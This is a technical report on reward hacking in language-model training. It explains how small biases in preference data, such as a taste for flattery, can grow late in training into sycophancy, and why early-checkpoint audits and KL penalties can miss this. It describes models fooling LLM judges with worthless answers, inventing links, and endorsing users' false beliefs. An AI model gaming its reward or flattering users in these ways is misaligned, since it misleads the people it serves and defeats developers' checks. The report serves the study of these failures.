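# Late emergence of proxy exploitation in training, and what early checkpoint audits miss

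## Proxies, biased preference data and checkpoint audits

Proxy exploitation, better known as reward hacking, occurs when a model scores highly on the measure that training optimises without doing what its developers wanted. In language models, it can arise from a small flaw in the human judgements behind that measure. The timing also matters, because developers often test a model after brief training and use the results to decide how to continue.

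In an invented example, a developer pays raters to compare pairs of replies from language models. In some pairs, the two replies are equally good except that one begins by praising the user. Raters with no taste for flattery would split evenly on these pairs, but these raters choose the flattering reply 53% of the time. Before training, the developer's model opens with praise in 0.1% of its replies. Each figure looks harmless on its own.

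A tilt of three points is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic for 23 features, then predicted the human choices from the labels. With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance of being preferred by up to about 6%, and agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. In a larger study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference for agreement than many had supposed. They graded pairs from three datasets and compared how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one with how often it was the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes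 from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome. Excluding them, the more agreeable reply won about 59%, 59% and 52% of the time, respectively.

Bias explains only part of those win rates, since agreeing with a user who is right is good service. On invalid claims about moral and personal matters, where agreement is a fault, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Whether a dataset has a bias like the one in the example seems to depend a good deal on who the raters were and what they were asked.

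### From preferences to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Researchers call the model in training, viewed this way, the policy. The true objective is what the developers want from the model, and experiments use a trusted "gold" or "clean" score to stand in for it. Training requires a number that can be computed millions of times, so developers optimise a proxy, a measurable substitute for the true objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts human ratings, AI judges and automatic checkers such as unit tests as proxies, because each leaves out part of what people care about.

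A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use such pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt with a reply and outputs a single number, r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and the chance for the higher-reward reply rises with the difference in reward. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. For the flattering replies, a win rate of 53% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly will therefore give praise a bonus of about 0.12.

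In the next stage the policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is the model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for replies roughly like those it was trained on. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the same divergence by 1/β instead, so in its formulas a large β lets the policy move further from the reference. Both versions control optimisation pressure, which is how far training or selection has pushed the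 policy towards high proxy scores. Selection exerts this pressure without any training when a developer samples many replies and keeps the one with the highest reward.

A second language model can replace the reward model and grade replies against a written rubric, but this judge can also be biased. Bhattacharjee's team searched for values that might lead a judge to favour agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps against rubrics built on them. Rubrics that stressed these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. The team had picked the values for this tendency, and values drawn at random moved the model in both directions, so the experiment shows that a judge's rubric can introduce a bias but not how often this happens.

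Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. They showed that the best policy under the penalised objective fixes the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, as β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for a reply divided by the reference's probability. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

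loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

Here w is the preferred reply, l the rejected one, π the policy, π_ref the reference and σ the same S-shaped function as before. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and a pair counts for more when the policy currently ranks its two replies in the wrong order. At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so every pair has the same weight. Of every 100 pairs in the example, 53 then push the policy towards praise and 47 push it away, leaving a net push of six pairs towards praise.

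### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

In one training step, the software processes a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights once. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at a given step.

Reward model training can be short. *HelpSteer3* (2025), a paper on a dataset of human feedback and edits, describes a reward model for which one epoch took 94 steps of 128 examples, about 12,000 examples in all. The developers saved a checkpoint every ten steps and found the lowest loss on held-out data at step 80. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports one epoch over 200,000 pairs for its reasoning model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports DPO runs of 1,000 steps with a batch size of 128.

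In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new replies to the prompts throughout training. A second pass through the same prompts therefore produces different data, so steps are a more natural measure of training length than passes. Developers also do not always fix the length of a run in advance. The Olmo team released a 32-billion-parameter model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps for the next release, so the first release's final checkpoint became an early checkpoint of the second. The team stopped there for lack of computing power, while performance was still rising.

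### Systematic bias and random error

Raters sometimes misread replies or click the wrong button. These errors average out if they affect flattering and plain replies equally. A systematic bias consistently favours the same feature, so collecting more labels from the same raters measures it more precisely but does not remove it. In 100 pairs of equally good replies, chance typically moves the win rate by about five percentage points, which is enough to hide a three-point bias. In 10,000 pairs, chance moves it by about half a point, and the bias is easy to see.

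Shapira and colleagues define this bias precisely for sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's false belief. They ignore sampling noise and consider only mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. The bias is the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply. The running example has a bias of 0.12 under the same definition, with praise replacing agreement.

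The average log-odds can favor one kind of reply while the count of wins favors the other. Suppose raters chose the flattering reply 53% of the time in 95 of 100 pairs, but only 5% of the time in the other five, where the praise was grotesque. The flattering replies would still win 50.6% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds would be slightly negative, about −0.03, so a reward model that fitted these raters exactly would score the plain replies higher on average. The running example avoids this by assuming 53% for every pair.

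Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy which scores every reply too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising it favours the right replies. An error does damage only if it changes the ranking. OpenAI found such an error in its own training. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT tended to score replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other replies to the same problem (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

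Preference data can also become biased without a rater or judge. For its reasoning model, the Olmo team took the preferred reply from a large model and the rejected reply from a much smaller one, on the heuristic that the large model reasons better. If the large model also opened its replies with praise more often, the pairs would favour praise.

### Exploitation is not overfitting

An overfitted model has memorised its training examples instead of learning the pattern behind them, so it does well on those examples and badly on held-out data of the same kind. Testing on held-out data is the standard way to detect this. Reward models are prone to overfitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that training for several epochs quickly overfitted the reward model and clearly worsened its validation loss, so the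 team trained for a single epoch.

The same test set does not protect against proxy exploitation. If the developer in the example sets aside a tenth of the pairs, those pairs were still judged by the same raters, with the same weakness for praise, so a policy that has learned to flatter will score well on them too. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert makes the same distinction, treating over-optimisation as a problem of measurement and overfitting as a problem of generalisation. He also describes a stricter check from Anthropic. Researchers there split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. Disagreement between the two reward models exposes quirks that only one of them has. This check should miss a preference that all the raters share, because it will be in both halves.

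Authors differ on whether "hacking" must do harm. Wang and colleagues use the word only for optimisation that raises the proxy while making the true objective worse. Wahi treats that pattern as one sign among others, since an exploit can also raise the score and leave quality unchanged. In this report, proxy exploitation means behaviour that raises the proxy score without serving the true objective. This wider sense fits the running example, in which a compliment adds nothing and the answer after it may be as good as before.

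Proxy exploitation can look like improvement. *Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models and their data, describes models that offered many more links after DPO, especially on sensitive topics. Almost all the addresses were made up. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics and offline benchmarks were good, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy.

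### The early-checkpoint audit

Full training runs are expensive, so developers try data out on a small scale first. To choose data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates written answers, the Olmo team started with a base mix of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 more from one candidate source at a time, and measured the effect on benchmarks. The final mix for the smaller model had about 2.3 million examples. Later, when choosing among DPO checkpoints, the team used both benchmarks and a set of informal questions that they call "vibe-tests". These trials mostly tested whether the data made the model more capable.

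An early-checkpoint audit uses the same shortcut to check for unwanted behaviour. The developer trains the model briefly on the new data, tests a checkpoint, and approves the data for longer training if the checkpoint looks clean. The term is not standard, but the reason for checking early is simple: problems in a dataset are harder to trace and fix when they are found late. Goodfire describes developers who see a regression after DPO and have to guess which of 260,000 preference pairs caused it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, traced a harmful behaviour to particular pairs in the production data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, but they needed a purpose-built attribution method and had to retrain on modified data to confirm the cause. OpenAI had already begun to train GPT-5.5 when it found the source of the goblins, so it added an instruction to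 its coding tool's prompt to keep them out.

Prevalence is the share of the model's replies that show the exploiting behaviour, which is 0.1% at the start in the example. Onset is the training step at which prevalence first passes a stated threshold, say 5%, and stays above it. A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the behaviour becomes frequent in ordinary replies. An audit schedule specifies which checkpoints the developer tests, how many samples to use, and what happens after a failed test.

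Suppose the developer trains briefly on the 53% data, samples replies from the checkpoint, and finds praise in about one reply in a thousand, as before. The developer approves the data and starts the long run. Can the developer infer anything from the clean result about what the same data will do after ten times as much training, or can a bias in the data that has no visible effect at the first checkpoint dominate the replies at the last one?

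## How optimisation turns a small bias into a common behaviour

For a fixed reward model, the penalised objective has one best policy. The formula for that policy shows how a reward bonus of 0.12 can have almost no effect under weak optimisation pressure but determine most replies under strong pressure. From here on, β follows Shapira and colleagues' convention, in which the penalty weight is 1/β, so a larger β means more pressure.

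### Reweighting replies by their reward

Take the reference model's probability for each reply y to a prompt and multiply it by exp(βr(y)), where r is the reward. The products no longer add up to one, so divide each of them by their sum, Z:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

This is the best policy. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) × [log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + log Z]

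When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference model cancels out. For any policy π, the objective then equals

(1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Two replies with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If one reply's reward is higher by d, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(βd), where β is the optimisation pressure. Doubling β squares this factor, so a small, steady advantage compounds as pressure increases.

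The formula describes an ideal case in which training can give every reply exactly the probability it should have, whereas training a real network changes the probabilities of many replies at once. Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, approximate π* only near convergence and with a flexible enough model. π* is the policy that training moves towards at a given pressure, and a checkpoint taken before convergence may be far from it.

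### Which behaviours spread

Let g be 1 for a reply that shows some behaviour and 0 for a reply that does not. Under π*, the prevalence of the behaviour is the average of g × exp(βr) over the reference model's replies, divided by Z, and Z is itself the average of exp(βr). Subtracting the starting prevalence leaves

change in prevalence = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the reference model. The behaviour spreads if it is more common among high-reward replies, with exp(βr) as the measure of how much each reply counts. The raters need not care about the behaviour itself. If replies that open with praise also tend to be longer, and raters like length, praise will spread without any bias in its favour.

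For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the identity takes a more useful form. Write p for the starting prevalence, m₁ for the average of exp(βr) among replies with the behaviour and m₀ for the average among the rest:

change in prevalence = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

When optimisation pressure is weak, a model that nearly always answers the same way is almost immune, as Shapira and colleagues conclude, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. Their conclusion does not hold under strong pressure, because the ratio of m₁ to m₀ can grow without limit as β rises. Any behaviour with a nonzero starting probability can then become dominant, even if it starts at one reply in a thousand.

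When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in prevalence is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the behaviour − mean reward without it)

Under weak pressure, the direction of the drift depends only on which group of replies has the higher mean reward. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference in means has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction.

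### The running example under rising pressure

Suppose that flattering and plain replies have the same distribution of rewards, except that praise adds a bonus of 0.12. Optimisation then multiplies the initial odds of a flattering reply by exp(0.12β), whatever the distribution's shape.

| β | Odds of praise multiplied by | Replies that open with praise | Small-β approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
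| 10 | 3.3 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 37 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | about 400 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 80 | about 15,000 | 94% | 1.1% |

Prevalence follows an S-shaped curve, reaching 5% of replies at a β of about 33, 50% at 57 and 95% at 82. The growth rate is 0.12 × p(1 − p), where p here is the current prevalence, so growth is slow when the behaviour is rare and fastest when half the replies show it. A straight line fitted to the first part of the curve predicts a prevalence of 0.7% at a β of 50, but the true figure is 29%.

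The position of the curve depends on both the bias and the starting prevalence. If the raters chose the flattering reply only 51% of the time, the reward difference would be about 0.04, and reaching each threshold would take three times as much pressure. If 1% of replies opened with praise at the start, instead of 0.1%, each threshold would come about 19 units of β sooner. So even a bias that is certain to make the behaviour common eventually can need a lot of pressure before anyone sees it. These figures measure pressure, not training steps or epochs.

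### Selecting the best of many replies

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-reward reply out of N samples from the reference model, works in a similar way. Let U be the share of the model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. That reply beats the other N − 1 with probability U^(N−1), and it could have been any of the N draws, so selection multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1). The change in prevalence is

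N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Unlike π*, this describes the selection process exactly. Only the rank of a reply matters, and the multiplier cannot exceed N. Keeping the best of 64 replies can therefore raise the rate of praise from 0.1% to at most about 6%. The effect is usually far smaller. For example, if other differences between replies make rewards normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.12 raises the rate from 0.1% to only about 0.13%.

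Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy using best-of-N. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher mean reward. This share was about the same for the smallest and largest reward models.

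They then sorted the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to replies from a separate model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction well, because the gap was measured on one model's replies and the drift on another's. A PPO-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the version before reinforcement learning, but that comparison uses only one pair of checkpoints and does not vary the amount of training.

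The 30–40% figure is less certain. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone and length as well as in agreement, and the paper acknowledges that the reward models may have responded to style. The same reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so sycophancy can grow on some questions while the model becomes more accurate on others.

### Why the direction can change

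As β grows, exp(βr) gives increasing weight to rare replies with very high rewards, and the mean reward becomes a poor guide to whether a behaviour will spread. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every reply with the behaviour has a reward of 1. The other replies have a reward of 0, except for a small fraction with a much higher one. If that fraction is 1% and its reward is 3, the mean for the other replies is only 0.03, so the behaviour spreads when β is small. Above a β of about 2.25, the rare replies have enough weight to make the behaviour less common than it was at the start.

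The opposite case is more troubling for an early audit. The paper describes it but doesn't work through an example, so consider a variant of the running one. Suppose most praise is clumsy, and raters choose clumsy praise over a plain reply 47.5% of the time. One flattering reply in a hundred contains a well-judged compliment, which raters choose over a plain reply 62% of the time. Relative to a plain reply, the reward is about −0.1 for clumsy praise and +0.5 for a well-judged compliment. Overall, flattering replies win 47.6% of comparisons, so both the win rate and the mean reward suggest that raters mildly dislike praise.

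At a β of 5, praise falls from 0.1% of replies to 0.07%. It then rises to 0.18% at a β of 10, 18% at 20 and 97% at 30. At 30, nearly all of the praise is the well-judged kind, which appeared in one reply in 100,000 before training. An audit at a β of 5 would find less praise than before training, and the developer could reasonably take this as evidence that the data discourages flattery.

The same problem affects attempts to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a behaviour from becoming more common than it was in the reference model. The developer subtracts an amount λ from the reward of every reply that shows the behaviour, where

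λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the original running example, λ is 0.12 at every pressure because the penalty cancels the bonus. In the variant with rare compliments, λ is zero at a β of 5, 0.27 at 20 and 0.35 at 30. A developer who set the penalty under weak pressure would conclude that none was necessary. The penalty also needs a reliable detector for the behaviour, since a model trained against a faulty detector can learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty mathematically and do not train a model with it.

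Their case for the sign change is also mathematical, and their experiments do not show a trained model reversing direction. In their plots of the rewards for three prompts, the distributions for agreeing and correcting replies are skewed to different degrees. This difference in the tails makes a reversal possible, but three prompts are little evidence of how common it is.

### From the rater to the policy

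The running example took the raters' 53% as given. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes one way such a bias could arise. Raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. The same person would then judge the same pair differently on a bad day, and the preferences of raters with the same employer and workload might shift together.

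Their model has three stages. In the first, a fraction f of the labels come from raters in the shifted state, which raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by δ, so the overall chance rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, to take illustrative values, the overall chance rises by three points and an even split becomes 53%. In the second stage, a reward model that fits the data exactly turns the 53–47 split into a reward difference of 0.12, as in the running example. In the third, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the validating reply by exp(0.12β), compared with a policy trained on unshifted labels.

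Shared working conditions make the average bias harder to measure, though not larger. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and give one label each, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups. Statistically, they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. With so few, chance typically moves an even split by about seven percentage points, so nobody could tell a three-point bias from luck.

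This is still a hypothesis, although its mechanism has been worked out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the size of the effect in real systems has yet to be measured, and that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference ranking. They also expect the shift to appear mainly on emotional prompts. If they are right, an average over all prompts would understate the bias on emotional ones.

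### How little biased data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) directly measured how a format bias in preference data affects a reward model. They started with about 72,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 and removed the samples that contained a chosen format, such as bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred reply had the format, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B for one epoch. They tested it on 200 pairs of replies that were identical except for the format.

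Without added biased pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data (roughly 100 pairs) and to 77.5% at 0.7% (about 500 pairs). Doubling the larger amount raised it only to 79.5%. The win rate for bold text started higher, at 57.5%, even though the team had removed every sample with bold text. It rose to only 61% with 0.14% biased pairs, but reached 88% with 0.7%.

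The result shows that biased pairs can be very scarce, but not that the bias can be very weak. Every added pair favoured the format, and almost nothing in the rest of the data favoured the opposite. In the running example, by contrast, 47 of every 100 relevant pairs push the other way. The win rates also measure how often the reward model prefers the format, not by how much, so they don't give the reward difference that the formula needs. A reward model that always gives lists a bonus of 0.01 would score 100% on this test, yet the bonus would affect the policy only under enormous optimisation pressure.

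Zhang and colleagues found large format preferences in existing judges too. In the same kind of test, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a link 87.25% of the time. One model trained with DPO had the opposite bias on bold text, choosing it in only 37.5% of pairs.

The team also trained policies against the biased reward models. Ordinary DPO, with one fixed set of pairs, made bold text and lists more common. Online DPO, in which the policy writes new replies for the reward model to label between rounds, increased them more, as did PPO. Online DPO had about as much format bias after its first round, with 20,000 prompts, as ordinary DPO had with 60,000. Adding prompts to ordinary DPO seemed to have little effect, while further online rounds kept strengthening the bias. The researchers suggest that a model can raise its reward more easily by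 picking up formatting than by improving its content.

### How far a KL penalty limits the growth

Developers include the KL penalty to stop a small bias from becoming common, which is a sound objection to the whole argument when β is fixed. With a penalty weight of 0.1, β is 10, and the ideal policy in the running example opens 0.3% of its replies with praise. Longer training would bring the policy closer to that figure, but not past it. A small bias can therefore stay small permanently, and some late checkpoints should show as little of it as the early ones.

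The weight of the KL penalty determines how tight the limit is. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 for DPO and an initial weight of 0.01 for PPO. In the running example, a weight of 0.01 means a β of 100 and praise in more than 99% of replies, if training gets that far and the weight stays constant. The same bias can therefore have opposite outcomes in two training setups that both use a KL penalty.

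The limit also assumes that the reference stays the same. In their online DPO runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference at each round, which performed better on prompts like those in training. The penalty is then measured from a new starting point each round, and the reweighting repeats. With the same reward model and ideal training each time, three rounds at a β of 20 are equivalent to one round at 60. Praise would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, then 11%, then 57%, even though the penalty never gets weaker. This may partly explain why the online runs showed more bias, but the policy also wrote fresh replies in every round, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

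Some developers adjust the penalty during training to keep the total KL divergence near a target. Such a target does not rule out praise. If the reference model opens one reply in a thousand with praise, a policy that always does so has a divergence of only ln(1000), or 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). However, other improvements in reward also count towards the target. Suppose that, apart from praise, rewards have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Pursuing those rewards adds about β²/2 nats, so a target of 50 nats corresponds to a β of 10, and praise stays at 0.3%. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the same target leads to praise in more than a quarter of replies, so a bias is most dangerous when replies differ little in reward for other reasons.

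The penalty can also fail when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the rewards of the reference model's replies are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If only the error causes the heavy tail, such a policy may be no better in true quality than the reference model.

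The proof works by making replies with extreme rewards more common, though still rare. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion replies. A policy that produces them once in a thousand replies raises the average reward by at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats because 99.9% of its replies are the same as before. With a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

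The result needs extreme errors, but the praise bonus is a constant 0.12, so it has no heavy tail. The running example is closer to another theorem by Kwa and colleagues. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without bound. Under those conditions, praise could dominate the replies while the answers themselves kept improving. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the independence assumption holds in practice, and they point out that light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome.

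They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary text from a chat model, the larger one gave rewards that were close to normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string in 1% of replies would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The catastrophic case cannot happen when the reward has a fixed maximum, and it looks unlikely for reward models of this kind, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and rewards from other sources may behave differently.

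A developer can also train without any KL penalty. In the formula, this corresponds to raising β without limit, and the ideal policy puts all its probability on the replies with the highest reward. If every good answer has a flattering version that earns 0.12 more reward, all of those replies will contain praise. A real run stops before reaching that point, and how close it gets depends on the learning rate and how many steps the developer runs.

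## Why exploitation of a bias can start late

A bias can act on the policy from the first training step and still take a long time to show, because a rare behaviour stays rare for a while even if every update makes it more likely. When the policy generates its own training replies, training also cannot reward a behaviour until the policy has produced it.

### Growth from a low base

Suppose that every epoch adds the same amount of optimisation pressure, Δβ. In the running example praise earns a bonus of 0.12, so each epoch multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.12 × Δβ). Taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition:

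log-odds after n epochs = starting log-odds + 0.12 × Δβ × n

The log-odds rise in a straight line. Prevalence is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)), which bends the line into the S-curve of the previous section. If each epoch adds about 13.4 units of β, it multiplies the odds by 5:

| Epochs | Log-odds of praise | Replies that open with praise | Added by this epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% | |
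| 1 | −5.3 | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| 2 | −3.7 | 2.4% | 1.9 points |
| 3 | −2.1 | 11% | 8.7 points |
| 4 | −0.5 | 38% | 27 points |
| 5 | 1.1 | 76% | 37 points |

The first and fifth epochs change the log-odds by the same amount, but the first raises the rate of praise by only 0.4 percentage points, while the fifth raises it by 37. The data, the reward and the training method stay the same throughout, so a sharp late increase doesn't require a change in any of them.

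The number of epochs before onset is the difference in log-odds between the threshold and the starting prevalence, divided by the gain per epoch. For a 5% threshold, that is 4.0 / 1.6, or about 2.5 epochs. A starting prevalence of 0.01% would delay onset by 1.4 epochs, and with a 51% win rate for flattery, onset would come after 7.4 epochs.

This calculation assumes a constant reward difference and no KL penalty against the starting model. Such a penalty would cap the growth, and at a β of 10 the growth would reach that cap before the end of the first epoch in the table. Equal pressure per epoch better describes training without a penalty, or with a new reference model every round.

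The third assumption is that training changes probabilities according to the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a reply's share grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this equation, which produces the straight line in log-odds. The equation follows from the natural gradient, a form of training that measures each step by how much the policy's probabilities change. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the same equation but calls it an idealised simplification, because ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently. In ordinary gradient ascent, each reply's logit (the raw score behind its probability) rises in proportion to both the reply's current probability and its reward advantage, so a rare reply gains even more slowly.

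Under ordinary gradient ascent, with only two kinds of reply and one logit for each, praise that starts at 0.1% takes half of the time it needs to reach 50% just to reach 0.2%. It spends about 98% of that time below the 5% threshold, compared with 57% under the replicator equation. A real language model follows neither rule exactly, because it has no separate logit for praise and learning to flatter on one prompt makes flattery more likely on others. But if ordinary gradient ascent is the closer description, the S-curve in the table understates how flat the early part of a run can look.

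### The policy learns only from replies it produces

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of replies and the judge scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage, and training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. If no reply in the batch contains praise, the update contains no information about the praise bonus.

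At 256 replies per step, a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.1% turns up about once every four steps. The well-judged compliment from the previous section initially appeared in only one reply in 100,000. A run of 300 steps would produce 76,800 replies, with a 46% chance that none of them contained such a compliment. In that case, its reward could not affect training, however large it was. DPO on fixed pairs avoids this cause of delay because the flattering replies are already in the data. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, *SimHack* (2026) found that sampling more replies per prompt can make exploitation start earlier, which is consistent with rare exploits turning up sooner.

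In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how well the rate of rewarded samples predicts which exploit appears and when. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems, with a language-model judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers took 14 families of these patterns and measured how often the starting policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates exposure. Multiplying exposure by the 256 replies in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

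The base policy rarely produced these patterns on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 replies belonged to any of the 14 families, so exposure would have been below 0.03 per step even with a judge that accepted everything. Three control runs without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. For the other runs, the researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, rotating these percentages among the families.

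Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and three random seeds. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and the remaining three were controls. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice each. Lyu and colleagues recorded an exploitation event for a family when wrong answers from that family that the judge accepted made up a share of all outputs at least five percentage points above its starting value at two consecutive tests. Twelve runs had an event, and in all twelve the family with the highest exposure was the first to have one. The family with the highest judge acceptance rate was first in only six of these runs, and the family with the highest production rate was first in two.

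Exposure also predicted the timing. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before the event, by which point families had between 234 and 804 rewarded replies. The fitted line predicts the event at about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and step 70 for an exposure of 4. No family with an exposure below 1.92 had an event in the main runs. A pattern that appears in 0.1% of replies and always fools the judge has an exposure of 0.26, for which the same line predicts an onset after step 1,100. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it suggests that a 300-step trial could end long before exploitation of such a pattern begins.

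The added patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, an unnaturally high share. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that one pattern was more common and the other fooled the judge more often. Their predictions, recorded before training, were right about which pattern would win in all six experiments. Every event fell within the predicted window, though at only 0.62 to 0.73 times the central estimate. The evidence still comes from one small policy and a list of exploits that the researchers knew in advance.

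### Competition from correct answers

Frequent rewards were not always enough. On easy problems no family had an event, even with an exposure of 9.4. The explanation that Lyu and colleagues give is that GRPO rewards a reply only for beating the rest of its group. In a group of eight in which the judge accepts a fraction q of the replies, an accepted reply has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is about 1.9 when q is 20%, roughly the level on hard problems early in training, and about 0.7 when q is 64%, which is typical of easy problems. An exploit that fools the judge is therefore worth much more when honest attempts usually fail. The easy and hard problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

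An exploit can also start late because another one started first. In six of the 46 runs in the study, a second pattern had its own event after the first pattern's, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often. In three of these runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by the end, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. As the first pattern fills the groups, the average reward approaches what that pattern earns, and its advantage shrinks towards zero. A pattern that the judge accepts more often still scores above the average, as long as the policy keeps producing it.

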